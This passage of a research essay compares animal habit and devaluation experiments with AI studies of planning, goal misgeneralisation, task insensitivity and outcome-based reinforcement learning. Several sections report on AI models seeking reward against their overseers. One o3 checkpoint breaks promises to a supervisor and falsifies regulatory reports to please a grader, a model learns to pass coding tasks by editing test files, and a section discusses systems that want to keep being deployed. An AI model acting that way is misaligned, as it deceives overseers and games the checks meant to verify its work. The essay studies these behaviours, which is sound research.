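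This weakens the objection that the hopeful argument fails merely because networks lack a second controller. But it does little to support the argument, because habits in this model depend on when presses are rewarded, not on how strongly the rate of reward depends on the rate of pressing. Yamada and Toda separated these two factors by combining ratio and interval schedules. If the animal has to complete a ratio requirement before a short interval begins, working faster still earns more food, but pausing is also rewarded. The model forms habits on this schedule, but not when the interval comes first. Rate-correlation theory predicts the reverse. When Yamada and Toda published their model, nobody had tested these predictions about habits in animals.

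The model also stays goal-directed when it has two levers for different foods. This is partly because the other lever is still worth pressing during the test, but Kosaki and Dickinson's rats remained sensitive to devaluation even when only one lever was available in the test.

An AI agent might develop something similar. For example, a coding agent that runs its tests between all its other steps might keep doing so when nobody wants the results. But an unreliable grader would not encourage this the way an interval schedule does, because random mistakes do not make a command more likely to be rewarded after a pause.

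### Planning without a built-in planner

Experiments suggest that model-free training can give a recurrent network more than habits, even though the training method includes no planner. Moskovitz and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2018), who found that such networks could learn genuinely model-based computations. Training changes the weights slowly, but the network's activity also carries information from one trial to the next, which lets the network adapt within an episode.

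Wang and colleagues used a two-step task in which each first choice usually leads to one of two states and occasionally to the other. Each state may then give a reward. When a choice leads to its less likely state and is rewarded, a model-free learner will tend to repeat the choice, while a planner will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to that state.

Akam and colleagues (2015) showed that if the transitions in this test never change, a learner can look like a planner by using a fixed rule that links the last rewarded state to a first choice. Later versions therefore change the transitions occasionally.

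Guez and colleagues (2019) gave similar behavioural evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They trained a recurrent network with no explicit model of the game. The network rivalled systems designed for planning and performed better with extra time to compute, but complicated heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

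Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internal activity of a network of this kind. It played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets, and performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. To test whether it represented future moves, they used linear probes, simple classifiers used to look for information in a network's activity.

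For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. Probes that read the network's activity did far better than similar probes that read the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do.

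Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels it started a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short one turned out to be impossible.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether these plans controlled the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long route, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the player or box as never using the short route and as setting off along the long one. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route:

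| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random changes varied widely, but the targeted changes worked much more often in every layer. This is strong evidence that the agent acted on the plans rather than merely representing them.

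Extra time to compute improved the agent's plans, but it would not help an agent that used a fixed table of responses. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes became better at predicting its later moves over those rounds. Early in training, versions of the network whose plans the probes could read more accurately also tended to benefit more from extra time.

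The network's layers have the same grid shape as the board, which probably makes this kind of planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Success in Sokoban also depends heavily on what the agent does, because solving a puzzle requires the right sequence of moves. The experiment shows that model-free training can produce planning, but it doesn't show that this would happen with loose rewards.

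Planning is also not quite the same as goal-directed action. The Sokoban agent uses predictions about what its moves will achieve, which corresponds to the belief in Perez and Dickinson's definition. But nobody tested whether it would stop if getting boxes onto targets lost its value. It might pursue that end out of habit whenever it sees boxes and targets, while still planning its moves flexibly, much as a person might carefully work out the best route to an office that has closed.

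### What contingency could still change

A network without separate habit and goal systems can still learn when to plan and when to respond from habit. A language model, for example, can use the same weights to answer immediately or to reason at length first, and training can make either more common.

Contingency could affect this choice if planning has a downside. Suppose that reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and developers subtract 0.05 from the reward for the extra text. With a perfect grader, reasoning adds 0.4 to the average reward, far more than the penalty. If the grader is so unreliable that a correct answer raises the chance of reward by only 0.1, reasoning adds just 0.04, which is less than the penalty, and the model should learn to answer immediately. Balleine and Dezfouli describe similar proposals that animals' brains weigh the benefits of planning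 against its downsides.

This is probably the best way to defend the hopeful argument without relying on brain anatomy. It supports only the weak version, since the model learns not to plan on tasks where planning adds too little reward, and could still plan elsewhere. It also depends on how much training penalises reasoning, because without a penalty, reasoning would earn slightly more reward even from the unreliable grader.

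A network without a second controller might still form habits, and loose rewards might still encourage them. But the lack of a second controller removes the main reason to expect networks to respond to reward schedules as rats do. Habit-like and goal-directed computations can share the same weights, so researchers can't tell from a network's architecture or training method which of them produces a particular action. They need a test such as devaluation to find out.

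## What would count as devaluing the reward of a deployed model?

To test for habits in animals, experimenters make the food unwanted after training, then count how often the animal responds when no food arrives. The first step has no obvious counterpart in AI. A deployed model usually goes through only the second step. It receives no reward and its weights stay fixed, but nothing has made the results it learned to produce less valuable.

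In this situation, a habit and a goal can look identical, as they would in rats that experimenters had never made ill. A coding agent might fix a bug because it is trying to produce working code, or because bug reports trigger the kinds of edits that earned reward in training. As long as its users want working code, it will write the same fix either way.

In the animal test, a rat that gets no food gradually stops pressing the lever, even if it was pressing from habit, because it is still learning. A deployed model's weights don't change, so a habit stored in them could last as long as the model is in use. The model can adapt only through its context, the text it is currently working from, which may include error messages or user complaints.

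It is also unclear what there is to devalue in a deployed model. A pellet both trains the rat and feeds it, whereas a network's reward is only a number that the network usually never sees. Experimenters cannot make this number disgusting as they can a pellet, but they can change the user's task, the world the model acts in, or the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

### A devaluation test for language models

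Schulz and Scheuber propose a test close to the animal procedure. Experimenters would reward a language-model agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length. They would devalue one of the outcomes, either by telling the agent that this outcome is now worthless or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. They would then test both copies without feedback.

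The silent version is hard to carry out. If everything earned zero reward during this phase, GRPO would leave the weights unchanged, as it did in the coin-flip experiments. If other outcomes still earned reward, the weights would change, but the agent might learn to stop giving the response. Experimenters avoid this problem with rats by removing the lever while they devalue the food.

Telling the agent is easier, but it might then imitate descriptions of habits in its training text. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest comparing the trained agent with a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but does not undergo it. If the told copy behaves the same way, the description alone could explain the result.

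Schulz and Scheuber also separate two reasons why an agent might keep responding for a worthless outcome. If its habits are too strong, this should happen only after long training, and the agent should still know which response earns which outcome. If its goal-directed control is weak, this should happen even after brief training, and the agent should know little about which response earns which outcome. Silencing the internal link from cue to response should restore sensitivity to the outcome's value in the first case but not in the second. They consider this the most informative part of the test, but it requires separate habit and goal components, which a standard network may lack.

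This test is only a proposal. Existing experiments make simpler changes, and most of them depart from devaluation in some important way.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind changed the agent's environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

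A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the coin itself mattered little. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a simple program that chose at random between ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

Moving the coin did not devalue it, since it was still worth 10. The result shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but leaves open whether it ran right from habit or had learned the goal of reaching the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for the second case. To tell the two apart, they compare how well goals and fixed rules explain the path τ that the agent takes:

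p_goal(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_rule(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R is a possible goal, d is a possible fixed rule, and η is the probability assigned to each before seeing the agent's behaviour. The agent counts as goal-directed if p_goal is larger on average.

Suppose a path has a probability of 0.5 if the agent wants to reach the right-hand end, and 0.9 if it follows the rule "move right and jump over obstacles". If the goal has a prior probability of 0.01 and the rule 0.001, and nothing else is plausible, p_goal is 0.005 and p_rule is 0.0009, so the agent counts as goal-directed. If both have a prior probability of 0.01, p_rule rises to 0.009 and the agent no longer counts as goal-directed. The definition makes the question precise, but the answer depends on how common we assume goals and rules are. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities only for a small grid world.

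Further tests on CoinRun suggested that the part of the agent that chose its moves had learned to go right, not to reach the wall. That makes habit a plausible explanation, because a direction is easier to follow from habit than a destination. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. A goal is more likely here, because each maze was different and no fixed series of turns would have worked. But nobody made the corner unwanted to see whether the agent would stop going there.

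More varied training largely solved the problem. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much better at going to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere. The agents' behaviour therefore came to depend on the coin once training included levels where they could reach the end without getting it.

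### Removing and replacing the task

With language agents, researchers can change what the user wants by editing the prompt. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, began by removing the task altogether. They took 400 situations from partway through recorded attempts in three text-based environments: household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, the current observation and the available actions as they were. The prompt allowed the model to ask the user a question instead of acting. Each model responded ten times to each situation, and these are the percentages of responses in which it acted:

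| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

The models acted more often when recent events suggested a next step. If an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, for example, the obvious step is to open the safe. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses to situations like this, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2% and 1.8%.

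This looks like behaviour triggered by a situation, but it could also be sensible inference from the earlier steps. Those steps came from an agent that knew the task, so if it carried a phone to a safe, the user probably wanted the phone in the safe. The high percentages therefore overstate how much of the behaviour is habit.

A model's action is harder to defend when the model recognised that it lacked the information it needed. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged missing requirements in 920 of its 960 actions. Liu and colleagues used a second model as a judge, and it judged that all 920 depended on the missing details. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it did not know the user's goal, then bought a grey curtain because it had selected grey one step earlier.

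Models also rarely asked for help when the task was incomplete or contradictory. In one set of 2,250 complete attempts, they asked nothing 82.2% of the time, even though a relevant question would have gotten them the full task. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84% with the full task to 52% with the damaged one. It never asked for help in 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one.

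Task replacement is closer to devaluation. Liu and colleagues replaced the task with a complete new one that made the recorded next action unsuitable, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They also checked that the new task was possible. If the recorded action selected a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. A model that keeps choosing blue is acting on cues from the situation, although the user no longer wants the result.

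Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models to imitate recorded responses, with the full task always in the prompt, and tested them on 458 replaced tasks. The models seldom took the old action before this training, but over 800 updates it became more common in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 1.0% to 18.9% of responses for Qwen3-32B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. The training used no reward, so the increase fits the theory that habits come from repetition alone.

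Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, using GRPO for 200 updates. The table shows how often it took the old action, as a percentage of all responses:

| Environment | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.37 | 21.1 | 12.55 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.48 | 10.2 | 2.56 |
| WebShop | 10.00 | 8.6 | 34.77 |

Reinforcement learning made the model less sensitive to the task in all three environments, although in most responses it still avoided the old action. This is probably the most direct evidence so far that rewarding a language agent can produce something like a habit. But it comes from one small model. The researchers also did not vary how closely reward depended on action, so the result gives no particular reason to think that loose rewards were responsible.

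Training on several environments at once may help. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate responses from all three environments, its use of the old action in ALFWorld rose by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 13.7 after training on ALFWorld alone. Mixed training made little difference in the other two environments. The result weakly resembles the finding that rats with two levers stayed goal-directed when rats with one did not.

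Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on responses that began by restating the task, but the old action still became more common. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A model's account of its goal is therefore poor evidence that the goal is guiding its actions.

### Training the habit away

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learn a shortcut. When the next step in a recorded attempt follows naturally from the previous ones, a model can predict it without consulting the task. In their measurements, attention to the words of the task fell during training and attention to the current observation rose. (Attention measures how much weight a network gives to each part of its input. It is an imperfect guide here, because later words can also carry information about the task.)

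Their remedy compares how unlikely the model finds the same recorded response under the real task and under a similar but different one. If L measures this unlikelihood, the ratio

ρ = L(different task) / L(real task)

is high when the response depends strongly on the task. The method adds a penalty,

max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ),

where ρ₀ is the ratio before training. If the two values of L start at 1.5 and 1.0, ρ₀ is 1.5. If training reduces them to 0.22 and 0.20, the model has become much better at predicting the response, but ρ has fallen to 1.1 and the penalty is about 0.31.

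A version of this method for reinforcement learning reduced the old action to 8.57% of responses in ALFWorld, 1.12% in ScienceWorld and 28.37% in WebShop. It also raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 points respectively. This weakens the hopeful argument, because it means that such habits make agents less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to remove them even if ordinary training produces them.

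### When the usual tools stop working

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and change which actions accomplish it. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards and have to notice when the sorting rule changes. Agents handled scheduling requests over 90 turns, using three groups of tools that could do the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a failure message. The working group changed without warning after turn 15, and could change again after turns 40 and 65.

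The table compares agents that faced no change at turn 40 with agents that had to switch to a group of tools that had never worked before. A turn counted as completed if the agent used at least one working tool and met the other requirements of the request. An agent followed a single routine if it called the same groups of tools on every relevant turn between two possible changes.

| Model | Turns completed, no change | Turns completed, new group | Turns without a working tool, new group | Periods with a single routine |
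|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 13% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 57% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 did best mainly because it kept calling several groups of tools at once. After the switch to a new group, only a quarter of its calls went to tools that worked. It usually completed the request, but it had not settled on the right tools.

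Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to change groups after a failure. Ye scored each model by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. Evidently, one instruction was enough for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to abandon their routines, so the routines seem weaker than the habits of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it finds disgusting.

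The other two models may have had stronger habits, or they may have been unable to follow the instruction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by testing an agent's basic abilities before changing its environment. The CoinRun result is easier to interpret because the agent could clearly still play the game.

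The weights stayed fixed throughout Ye's test, so the models must have developed their routines from the record of their earlier tool calls. Something like a habit can therefore form after deployment, within a single session. However, the models received a failure message whenever they called the wrong tool, so the test has the same weakness as a devaluation test that still delivers the food.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

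The closest existing experiment to devaluation comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4.

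A reward-seeking model and one that wants to help its developers normally behave the same way, because graders mostly reward what developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. Setting up this conflict in the prompt is unreliable because capable models may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and followed the user.

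Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, set in a fictional world where the grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so there was no behaviour to copy. They trained a second copy of the same model on documents with the preferences reversed.

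Reversing both preferences matters because of a problem that appeared in early trials. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. With opposite preferences, it has to side with one party. The measure is

gap = rate(grader prefers f, other party opposes f) − rate(grader opposes f, other party prefers f),

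where each rate is how often the model's work has the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. They first tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to every authority they read about.

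The next experiment involved honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed a restricted tool, and to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
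|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. In some cases, the late checkpoint acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning before choosing what it thought the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

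The late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed its actions would lead to, whereas a habit triggered by the coding task would have produced similar rates in both columns. The checkpoint had acquired this belief from documents, without ever experiencing a reward for breaking a promise. Like Adams and Dickinson's rats, it had to combine two things it had learned separately.

The method gave similar results for models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the test files. Although a model could do this from habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, this one also became much more responsive to the grader's preferences about coding style, which were unrelated to the cheating. On one style feature, its average gap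 in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think the training had not worked well enough to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

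The o3 results may not generalize far, because they come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the released o3 also went through safety training. The increase was clear in some of the main coding tests but uncertain in others. The extra documents may also have had unintended effects. In the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

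A small gap would also be hard to interpret. The model might not care about the grader's new preferences, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. Animal researchers face the same problem when an animal ignores devaluation. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned. In the discussion of the forum post *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects that more capable models may notice that the documents are false, which could make the problem worse.

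### Which outcome each test devalues

Liu and colleagues found that training made models less sensitive to the user's task, while Højmark and colleagues found that it made them more sensitive to the grader. These results are compatible because the tests change the value of different things:

| Test | What changes | What loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin | Where the coin is | Nothing, but running right no longer leads to the coin |
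| Replacing the task with "xxxx" | What the model knows about the user's wishes | Nothing, but the model can only guess what is valuable |
| Replacing the task with another | What the user wants | The original result, for the user |
| Set-shifting | Which tools work | Nothing, but the old tools no longer produce the result |
| Contrastive documents | What the model thinks the grader rewards | Finishing the task or being honest, as a way to please the grader |

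Training makes behaviour depend on a piece of information only if using it helps earn reward. Suppose the context alone reveals the right action in 95% of training situations, and a right action earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. Consulting the task can then add at most 0.05 to an average reward of 0.95, so training gives the model little incentive to do so. What graders reward may vary much more between training environments. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader will reward is useful in nearly all of them.

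One behaviour can therefore be a habit with respect to one outcome and goal-directed with respect to another. A coding agent might keep editing a program after the user has asked only for an explanation of the bug. Under task replacement, the editing would count as a habit. But if the agent would stop as soon as it believed that the grader penalised edits, it was pursuing the grader's approval. Researchers can likewise mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit when people want a snack for later.

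It is not yet clear whether any real model combines the two tendencies. Liu and colleagues trained fairly small models on chores, experiments and shopping, while Højmark and colleagues mostly tested o3 on programming. To find out, researchers would have to both replace the task and change beliefs about the grader in the same model, on the same problems.

Even the contrastive documents change only what earns the grader's approval, not the value of the approval itself, as if a different lever now produced the pellets. To devalue approval, researchers would have to convince a model that nobody was scoring its work, or that the score no longer mattered. This is difficult, because a reward-seeking model may treat any monitoring system in deployment as another grader.

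Anthropic ran a related experiment in which it suppressed its models' internal representations of being graded. According to system card passages quoted in the forum discussion of *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, these representations were less active in deployment than in the relevant training environments. Suppressing them mainly reduced superficial habits of style and presentation, and did not cause egregious misbehaviour. Most of the models' behaviour therefore did not seem to depend on awareness of a grader, but the experiment cannot show whether that behaviour came from habit or from other goals.

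Some of those goals could be similar to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AI systems that might want developers to keep deploying them, regardless of reward. Such a system would behave the same way after learning that its reward no longer mattered, so a researcher who devalued only reward would mistake its goal for a habit.

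## Does outcome-based training tighten the link and teach flexible pursuit of results?

The hopeful argument's second premise is that much AI training ties reward only loosely to what the system does. Outcome-based reinforcement learning casts doubt on this, because it rewards a whole attempt according to its checked end result. Developers increasingly use it for mathematics, programming and agents. If a tight link between behavior and reward teaches goal-directed action, their newest methods may be making habits less likely.

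Language models typically go through several kinds of training, which differ in what determines the updates. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program. In imitation, the model learns to predict a repair that somebody wrote. Nobody runs the model's own version, so whether it would work doesn't affect the updates. Liu and colleagues suggested that the model may not even need to use the task description.

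With human-preference rewards, people compare answers, and developers usually train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer. If people who cannot run the code prefer a working repair to a broken one 70% of the time, ΔP for working code is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The reward may depend much more closely on how convincing the repair looks than on whether it works. With outcome-based rewards, developers test the program. If the tests catch every mistake, ΔP is 1.

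### Tight for the attempt, loose for the step

A reward can be tight for a whole attempt but loose for each step within it. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so an algorithm like GRPO credits each success with 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure with 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the credit but not its sign.) Every step in an attempt receives the same credit, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and a correct diagnosis in a failed one gets −0.25.

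Comparing attempts corrects some of these errors:

| Step | Successes with the step | Failures with the step | Total credit | ΔP for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the error message | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | +0.75 | 0.40 |
| Renaming a variable | 1 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Searching the documentation | 1 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

If m of the G attempts contain a step, its total credit is ΔP × m(G − m)/G. The algorithm therefore responds to the contingency of individual steps, but it must estimate it from a few attempts. Searching the documentation may be useful even though it lost credit here, because the agent could have found the right page and then made an unrelated mistake.

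*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) links this problem to a decline in agents' ability to use tools. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve maths problems with tools, its accuracy rose, then fell below that of a baseline without tool use. It kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. Failed attempts contained more tool calls, partly because the model tended to try again after an error. If the final answer was wrong, even a successful retry received negative credit. The algorithm also gave longer attempts more weight, which turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

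Negative total credit does not by itself show that training discourages tool use. A stuck agent will often fail whatever it does next, and on average, a policy-gradient update depends only on differences between the actions available in the same situation. But one remedy raised this model's average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.61 percentage points. It kept total credit from falling below zero, compared attempts with and without tools, and rehearsed tool calls from successful attempts. The gain suggests that poor credit was at least part of the problem, although the rehearsal may account for some of the improvement.

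Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied tasks that completely separate the two kinds of contingency. In one, a coin flip decides whether an agent or a random process chooses each symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. The agent earns a reward only if the finished string has an even number of 1s. The reward depends entirely on the final count, but a single later random symbol makes odd and even equally likely. If the agent does not react to later symbols, a choice with ten steps left affects its chance of reward only if it also controls all ten, which has a probability of about 0.001. To do well, the agent has to keep track of whether the count is odd or even and use its last turn to make it even.

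With a basic learning algorithm, recurrent networks earned no more reward than random play on this task, even after five times the usual training. Linear probes that predicted the current count from the networks' activity were only 2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. A stronger algorithm raised this margin to between 13 and 20 points, and rewarding each step according to how much it improved the agent's prospects raised it to 30. Linking reward more closely to each step's effect therefore helped the networks learn about their situation, although the definition of success stayed the same.

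Allchin also tested 153 randomly generated tasks of this kind. In 106 of them, the networks did not learn to track the hidden state adequately, and they earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward in only 2 of those 106. When reward depended only loosely on each step, training mostly produced agents that failed rather than ones that succeeded through blind routine.

### Results and routines

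A grader that checks only the result leaves the agent free to choose how to reach it. If a shopping website moves a button, clicking the old spot earns nothing, but completing the purchase in any way earns full reward. Across many such changes, no fixed series of actions keeps succeeding, so the successful attempts are those in which the agent adjusted its actions to reach the result. A grader that checked each step against an approved procedure would instead reward following the procedure.

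If a website never changes, the same clicks succeed every time. Outcome-based training then strengthens the whole sequence of clicks, and an agent gains nothing by checking whether each one still makes sense. This would explain why reinforcement learning, even with reward tightly linked to success, made Liu and colleagues' small Qwen model more likely to continue an old action after they replaced its task.

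*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes another way routines can develop. The researchers found that agents' reasoning could stay varied while losing its connection to the problem, which they call template collapse. To detect it, they measured how well a piece of reasoning could be matched to the problem that prompted it. Completely generic reasoning would be matched to the right one of 64 problems only 1.56% of the time.

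They trace the collapse to problems on which all of a model's attempts earn similar rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The variance is 0.19 when two of eight attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. When it is zero, the reward doesn't change the model. Other parts of training still do, such as a penalty for departing from the original model and a bonus for varied output, but they don't depend on what a particular problem requires.

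To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues divided problems into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. The lower the variance, the worse the model performed and the weaker the link between its reasoning and the problem. Leaving out low-variance problems raised one model's success rate in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%.

These results give the hopeful argument some support, since a weak reward signal made networks' reasoning more rote. But reward can vary without being contingent on what the agent does. A reward decided by a coin flip has the maximum variance of 0.25 and a ΔP of zero. Wang and colleagues saw this problem in FrozenLake, a game in which the player can slip at random. Selecting high-variance problems helped when up to half of the moves were random, but the benefit disappeared at 80% and above. The collapse into rote reasoning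 also made agents worse at their tasks, so developers would have good reason to prevent it.

### The key and the hammer

Testing whether outcome-based training makes agents stubborn or flexible requires knowing what an agent believed beforehand and when it should change its mind. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they knew both. An agent has to remove obstacles to leave a room, and has two possible tools for each. For a locked chest, the usual tool is a key, which normally works 80% of the time, while the other tool, a hammer, does nothing. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. A failed key produces the same message in both cases.

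If ν is the chance that a lock has changed, the probability of a change after k failures is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

With ν at 5%, this probability, π, rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last try, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the agent should switch to the hammer once π exceeds about 44%. For this lock, that happens after two failures with the key.

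Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games. The player in these games switched tools with probability π(k), so it hedged between the tools and did not always choose the better one. They then applied GRPO, rewarding the models for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. The table shows how much of its probability the model gave to the hammer:

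| Chance that the lock has changed | Failures so far | π(k) | Hammer before reinforcement learning | Hammer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Training moved the models towards the better choice in all three cases, even though the key wins most games and training could therefore have reinforced its use. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

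The models changed their actions when the evidence suggested the old ones would no longer work, which is part of what goal-directed action requires. They could still have been following a rule such as "after two failures, use the other tool". Nobody tested whether they would stop opening chests if leaving the room became worthless, so the experiment does not show that their behaviour depended on the value of the result.

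### When the right action is too rare

The same reward had the opposite effect when the models had rarely seen anyone switch in time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games by a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. Of 30 runs, 21 learned to switch when the training games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key and cut the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

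The model usually learned to switch tools for every kind of obstacle or for none. In 53 of 210 runs it learned all nine tested rules, in 138 it learned none, and in 19 it learned some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general skill of switching tools after failures, which is more flexible than a separate habit for each obstacle.

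Which runs succeeded depended mainly on how many groups of attempts would include at least one winning switch. The researchers could estimate this before reinforcement learning. If a model has a chance q of switching and winning in one attempt at a problem, a group of N attempts has a chance of

1 − (1 − q)^N

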